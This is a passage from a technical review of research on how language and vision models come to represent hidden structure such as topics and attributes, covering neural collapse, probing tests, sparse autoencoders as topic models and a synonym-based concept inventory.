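An earlier explanation relies on contexts that repeat. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, studied an idealised model in which the vectors for contexts followed by the same set of words converge to the same direction, even if the words' frequencies differ between contexts. The softmax needs an infinite difference in scores to give a word zero probability, so training keeps lengthening the vectors. The part that grows depends only on which words follow each context. A second part stays finite and sets the frequencies of those words.

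The analysis treats each context's representation as a vector that training can place anywhere, whatever words the context contains. It also requires each vector to have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has words. The main test used a four-layer transformer and simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 words. Only about 400 of the roughly 3,050 contexts were distinct, so each distinct context appeared seven or eight times on average. The similarities between the trained network's representations closely resembled the predicted pattern.

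Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend this into an account of meaning. They make a table with one row per word and one column per context, with a 1 where the word ever follows the context and a 0 elsewhere. They subtract each column's average and apply the singular value decomposition. They call each resulting direction a concept, although it need not be a discrete variable. In sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]", the first direction separated animals from plants, and the second separated mammals from other animals. Narrower categories, such as felines, appeared as combinations of signs on several directions. They argue, using known results for simple linear networks, that training learns the directions with the largest singular values first.

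This is close to latent semantic indexing with contexts in place of documents, and it needs no generative model with hidden variables. Suppose only "goal" and "team" can follow a football context, and only "salt" and "oven" can follow a cooking context. The football column is then (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and the cooking column is its negative, so one direction separates the two subjects. If only "goal" and "team" can follow hockey contexts too, those contexts converge to the football direction regardless of the words' frequencies.

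In the original football and cooking language, every word can follow every context, so each column becomes zero after centring and the growing part of the representation vanishes. The account therefore explains structure that comes from words never following a context, but not from words being more or less frequent. In a small sample, a word that happens not to follow a context also counts as impossible.

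If every context appears only once, each column contains a single 1. Any two contexts with different next words are then equally dissimilar, so the result is again neural collapse. Shared next words can't explain how a network finds similarities between contexts that never repeat, at least if each context is treated as an indivisible unit.

### Latent structure that appears early and fades

Zhao and colleagues studied this case with an artificial language built from two colours and four shapes. Each of its 800 inputs consists of a unique number, a shade such as "dark red", and a variety of shape such as "small circle". The network has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle", which are represented only as arbitrary tokens. Every input has exactly one label, so neural collapse theory predicts eight equally spaced points.

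They trained transformers with one to eight layers for 10,000 passes over the data. At each stage, they computed the dot product between the last-layer vectors of every pair of inputs and correlated the table of values with two predictions. The first is that similarity equals the number of attributes two inputs share, so a red circle is closer to a red square than to a blue star. The second is that similarity depends only on whether the inputs have the same label.

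Early in training, the vectors reflected the shared attributes, with correlations close to 1 in some models. The correlation with the attributes later fell while the correlation with the labels rose. The largest networks showed both stages most clearly, so the early structure was not simply a result of having too few dimensions.

The first correlation can be misleading because two inputs with the same label always share both attributes, so even a fully collapsed network would score 0.71. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs with different labels. Pairs that shared an attribute were again more similar early in training, and the effect weakened later.

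Two other languages were more like natural text. In one, the categories of the subject and verb together determined the category of the object, and some verb categories were much more common than others. In the other, nested brackets determined which earlier token set the category of the last token. Both showed the same early structure, but the later collapse was less complete. In the language with brackets, the categories remained faintly visible even after 10,000 passes, especially in narrow networks.

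A simpler model suggests why the structure appears. It adds up one vector for each feature of the input, scales the sum to length one and passes it to a fixed classifier. Changing the vector for "red" in response to one input also moves every other red input. Zhao and colleagues prove that this effect dominates the first training step if the initial predictions are nearly even. With 100 inputs per label, the step moves a red circle 201 units toward its own label's direction, 100 units toward each of the four labels that share its colour or shape, and not at all toward the other three. But each input also has a vector for its unique number, so later training can place it independently of the rest. The collapse is exact if training reaches the best possible loss.

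This also suggests that the earlier account leaves out the parts that inputs share, even though no whole input repeats. "Dark red", for instance, appears in about 133 inputs with four different labels. The result therefore shows that links between parts of contexts can be enough for latent structure to arise, because a network can't at first place two contexts independently if they share words. It does not show that latent structure can arise without any statistical link between contexts and next words.

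### What the early phase implies for large models

Developers train large language models on most text only once or a few times, not 10,000 times. These models may therefore stay in something like the early phase, but Zhao and colleagues leave this open and expect fresh data would change the results. Complete collapse would also need almost as many dimensions as there are next words. GPT-2 has at least thirty times as many tokens as last-layer dimensions, so it can't space all the tokens equally.

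Short contexts are another difference, because the first few words of a document do recur across documents with different continuations. Predictions from these short contexts are a tiny share of those in a long document, but they might help a model form categories that it then uses in longer contexts. No experiment has yet separated this effect from the effect of repeated parts.

Collapse was generally strongest near the output. In the first language, the shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers, so a probe of the last layer could miss structure that the network still has. The experiment with the colour language tests whether related inputs have similar representations, but it does not test whether a network encodes a posterior, because each input fully reveals its attributes.

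The order of learning resembles that in the experiments with noisy factors, where networks adopted a factored form before adding interactions. A network's representations may therefore depend on when training stops.

### Deeper hidden variables take more text

Not all latent structure appears early, however. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, analyse text generated by a tree of hidden symbols. A symbol at the top expands into several symbols, each of those expands in turn, and after L rounds the result is a string of words. Each symbol has m equally likely expansions, and no two symbols share one. If there are v symbols at each level, a network trained to predict words needs a number of texts of the order of

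v · m^(ℓ+2)

to recover the hidden symbols ℓ levels above the words.

With eight symbols per level and four expansions each, this gives about 500 texts for the first level and 33,000 for the fourth, apart from a constant factor. The number rises because the network has to detect a correlation between a hidden symbol and a distant word, and every expansion between them weakens that correlation. Korchinski and colleagues show that a method that predicts its own hidden symbols needs roughly the smaller number at every level, because its targets are always close by in the tree, which isn't true of language models that predict words.

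The symbol at the top, effectively a latent class for the whole text, is a special case because no amount of unlabelled text is enough to identify it. The top symbols are equally common and so are their expansions, so nothing in the data shows which expansions belong to the same symbol. The class "football" in the earlier examples is much easier to find because it affects every word directly. The tree is an artificial extreme, since real words are ambiguous and real expansions are not equally likely, but it shows that a property of an entire document can be harder to learn than a local one.

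### What a successful probe shows

Suppose that a network has been trained and a linear probe reads a latent variable from it accurately. Kutluozen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of representation that would allow this. In what they call a linear world model, the representation has the form

f(x) = W z(x) + μ + ε(x),

where z lists the latent variables, μ is a constant, and the remainder ε is uncorrelated with z and varies little compared with Wz. The latent variables then account for most of the differences between representations. The alternative is a kernel machine, which computes a large number of nonlinear functions of its input. A probe can combine some of these to recover z, but it could recover many other quantities in the same way, and most of the variation is unrelated to z.

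The probe scores well in either case, so Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests. The first is reverse predictivity, which they also used on random networks. It is the share of the variance in f(x) that the latent variables explain. With r latent variables, it can't exceed the share contained in the r directions with the largest variance. The second test is whether those directions are linear functions of the latent variables. The third is to train a probe in one setting and apply it in another.

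In the simulation, the latent variables explained 99% of the variation in a wide network's representation when training penalized large weights, but only 78% without the penalty. Probes of the network worked equally well in both cases.

The tests on pretrained networks used image models. For one benchmark, the researchers generated scenes of people and animals in two visual styles and used probes to try to read their positions from DINOv3's features. The probes explained 88% of the variation in position, but the positions explained only 18% of the variation in DINOv3's features, compared with 2% for an untrained network. In one of the two styles, DINOv3 reached 35% of its ceiling and the untrained network reached 5%.

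Probes trained on one style also worked partly on the other. Their average correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained network. On photographs of faces, two pretrained models reached 28–36% of their ceilings, compared with 7–11% for untrained ones. The highest figure in any test was 53%. Pretraining clearly added structure related to the latent variables, but no network was close to a linear world model.

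The largest DINOv3 model represented the probed variables more accurately than the smallest, but those variables accounted for a smaller share of its representation. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of the variables' variation that the probes explained rose from 86% to 91%, while the share of the representation's variation that the variables explained fell from 26% to 17%.

Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work, where a low score would need careful interpretation. A model that predicts grammar, spelling and style can't devote most of its representation to subject matter, so a low share would not refute a topic theory. The tests also give low scores to a variable that a network encodes faithfully along a curve, as Llama encodes the days of the week. But a low share would count against the simplest theory, in which the next word depends only on the class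 posterior.

Some earlier experiments partly address the objection to probes. The study that read topics from GPT-2 included an untrained network for comparison, and the experiments with five factors counted dimensions and found few that could represent anything else.

### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* derives the training objective of sparse autoencoders from a version of LDA that generates a document's vector instead of its words:

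1. Draw topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions, which replaces the number of words.
3. For each contribution, draw a topic according to θ, then a direction close to that topic's own direction, and a strength from a gamma distribution.
4. Add up all the contributions, each multiplied by its strength, and add random noise.

A topic here is a direction in the space of vectors, and has no word probabilities. The derivation then assumes that each document has very many weak contributions, that contributions to a topic all point in the same direction, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent given θ. If a_k is the total strength of topic k and the columns of W are the topic directions, the document's vector D is Wa plus noise. With suitable priors, the most probable strengths are those that minimise

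‖D − Wa‖² / (2σ²) + β Σ a_k, with every a_k ≥ 0,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is the training objective of a common type of sparse autoencoder, which penalises the sum of its activations. A similar derivation covers the type that keeps only the k largest.

One step is questionable because the strengths match a document's topic proportions only when a parameter κ is large, but the final formula sets κ to 1. At that value, a document split evenly between two topics would have more than 90% of its total strength in one of them about 41% of the time.

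The same objective also follows directly from a model with no topic proportions, in which each strength has its own independent exponential prior. A sparse autoencoder is therefore compatible with a topic model but is not evidence that topics generated the vectors. Under either model, it gives the most probable strengths rather than a posterior over them, so its activations don't show how uncertain a language model is about a text's topics.

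The practical results are stronger. The researchers trained autoencoders with 3,072 features on document vectors from a separate text-embedding model. They then learned a word distribution for each feature and merged similar features into the desired number of topics. They compared this method with eight neural topic models on five collections of reviews, news and social media posts.

A language model judged the topics in two ways. It rated how closely each topic's top words were related, on a scale from 0 to 100, and it tried to spot an intruder among five of those words, where guessing would succeed 17% of the time. The averages were:

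| Measure | Autoencoder, 50 topics | Best other method, 50 topics | Autoencoder, 500 topics | Best other method, 500 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder found | 54.3% | 44.6% | 40.5% | 31.8% |
| Rating of related words | 77.3 | 70.2 | 71.2 | 59.6 |

The autoencoder's topics were the second most diverse at every number of topics tested. On three image collections, its topics were again the most coherent, but several other methods produced more diverse ones. The comparisons did not include LDA itself.

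These results show that the features can be grouped into recognisable themes. But the method doesn't identify a natural number of latent classes, because the user chooses the number of topics and can change it without retraining the autoencoder. With 50 topics, each topic combines about 60 features on average. The vectors also encode sentiment, length and style, so some features may track these instead of subject matter.

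The paper concludes that features are themes that together describe a vector, not directions for steering a model's behaviour. This would explain why other researchers have had trouble steering models with individual features. But the experiments measure topic quality and include no steering. The derivation concerns how to describe a vector, not how later layers use it, so a feature could be a theme and also affect a model's output.

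### One word in 45 concepts

In *Conceptizer*, Zheng and Shani (2026) built an inventory of 9,061 concepts to train language models on meanings as well as words. A concept here is a set of words that can replace one another in some context, such as "safety", "protection" and "security". The token "care" belongs to 45 of these concepts for the Llama and Qwen2.5 models. Researchers might hope for a simpler inventory if one class per text were a good description of language.

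Zheng and Shani built these concepts from synonyms, not from a model's internal vectors. Two language models and the dictionary WordNet proposed synonyms for words from educational web pages, and a third language model kept those that fitted the sentence. Zheng and Shani then grouped each word's synonyms into senses and merged similar senses of different words. The number of concepts depends on how similar two sets of synonyms must be to count as one sense, and four other similarity thresholds gave between 7,128 and 9,878 concepts.

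The figure of 45 also overstates how many meanings "care" has. The token belongs to 12 of the concepts only because it begins longer words, such as "careening" and "careworn". Zheng and Shani built the inventory from words chosen for having several senses. Tokens that belong to at least one concept belong to 11.9 on average with Llama's vocabulary and 8.3 with that of another model, Falcon3.

Single-class membership is a claim about texts, not words, so even an accurate count would not refute it. The inventory is more relevant to anchor words. Every token in the concept that contains "safety" also belongs to at least one other concept, so no single token identifies that concept. The evidence against one class per text comes from other findings, such as the separate directions that models have for tense, number and language.

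To train a model with the inventory, Zheng and Shani divide each token's probability equally among its concepts and add up the shares for each concept. They then add a loss that rewards the model for matching a target built from the observed word and its synonyms in that sentence. For example, after the words "practice the following sun", a small Llama model gives "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. Ordinary training rewards only "safety", the word that came next, but the added loss also rewards the concept that the two words share.

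The equal division is a convenience and doesn't produce a posterior over meanings. In the "sun safety" example, the target assigns 68.7% to the closest concept, but no set of token probabilities could give that concept more than 50%. About 58% of the training targets for Llama likewise assign a concept more probability than any set of token probabilities could give it.

Zheng and Shani continued training nine models with one to eight billion parameters. On new text, at the positions where the concept loss would apply, their models gave the observed word 2.6 to 3.8 times as much probability, and its synonyms 2.2 to 3.1 times as much, as models with ordinary continued training did. Scores on science questions rose by 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points, and scores on classifying sentiment and similar properties rose by 0.5 to 1.0. Results on commonsense tasks were about the same, and predictions over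 all tokens became slightly worse.

A control with randomly assigned synonyms did worse than concept training on nearly all the knowledge and sentiment comparisons, which suggests that the choice of synonyms matters. But another control, tested on the three smallest models, used no concepts and gave extra weight to the observed word at the same positions. It did about as well as concept training on the knowledge, sentiment and commonsense tasks, although it gave less probability to synonyms. The concepts therefore changed the models' word probabilities, but the gains on other tasks may have come from the extra weight on certain words.
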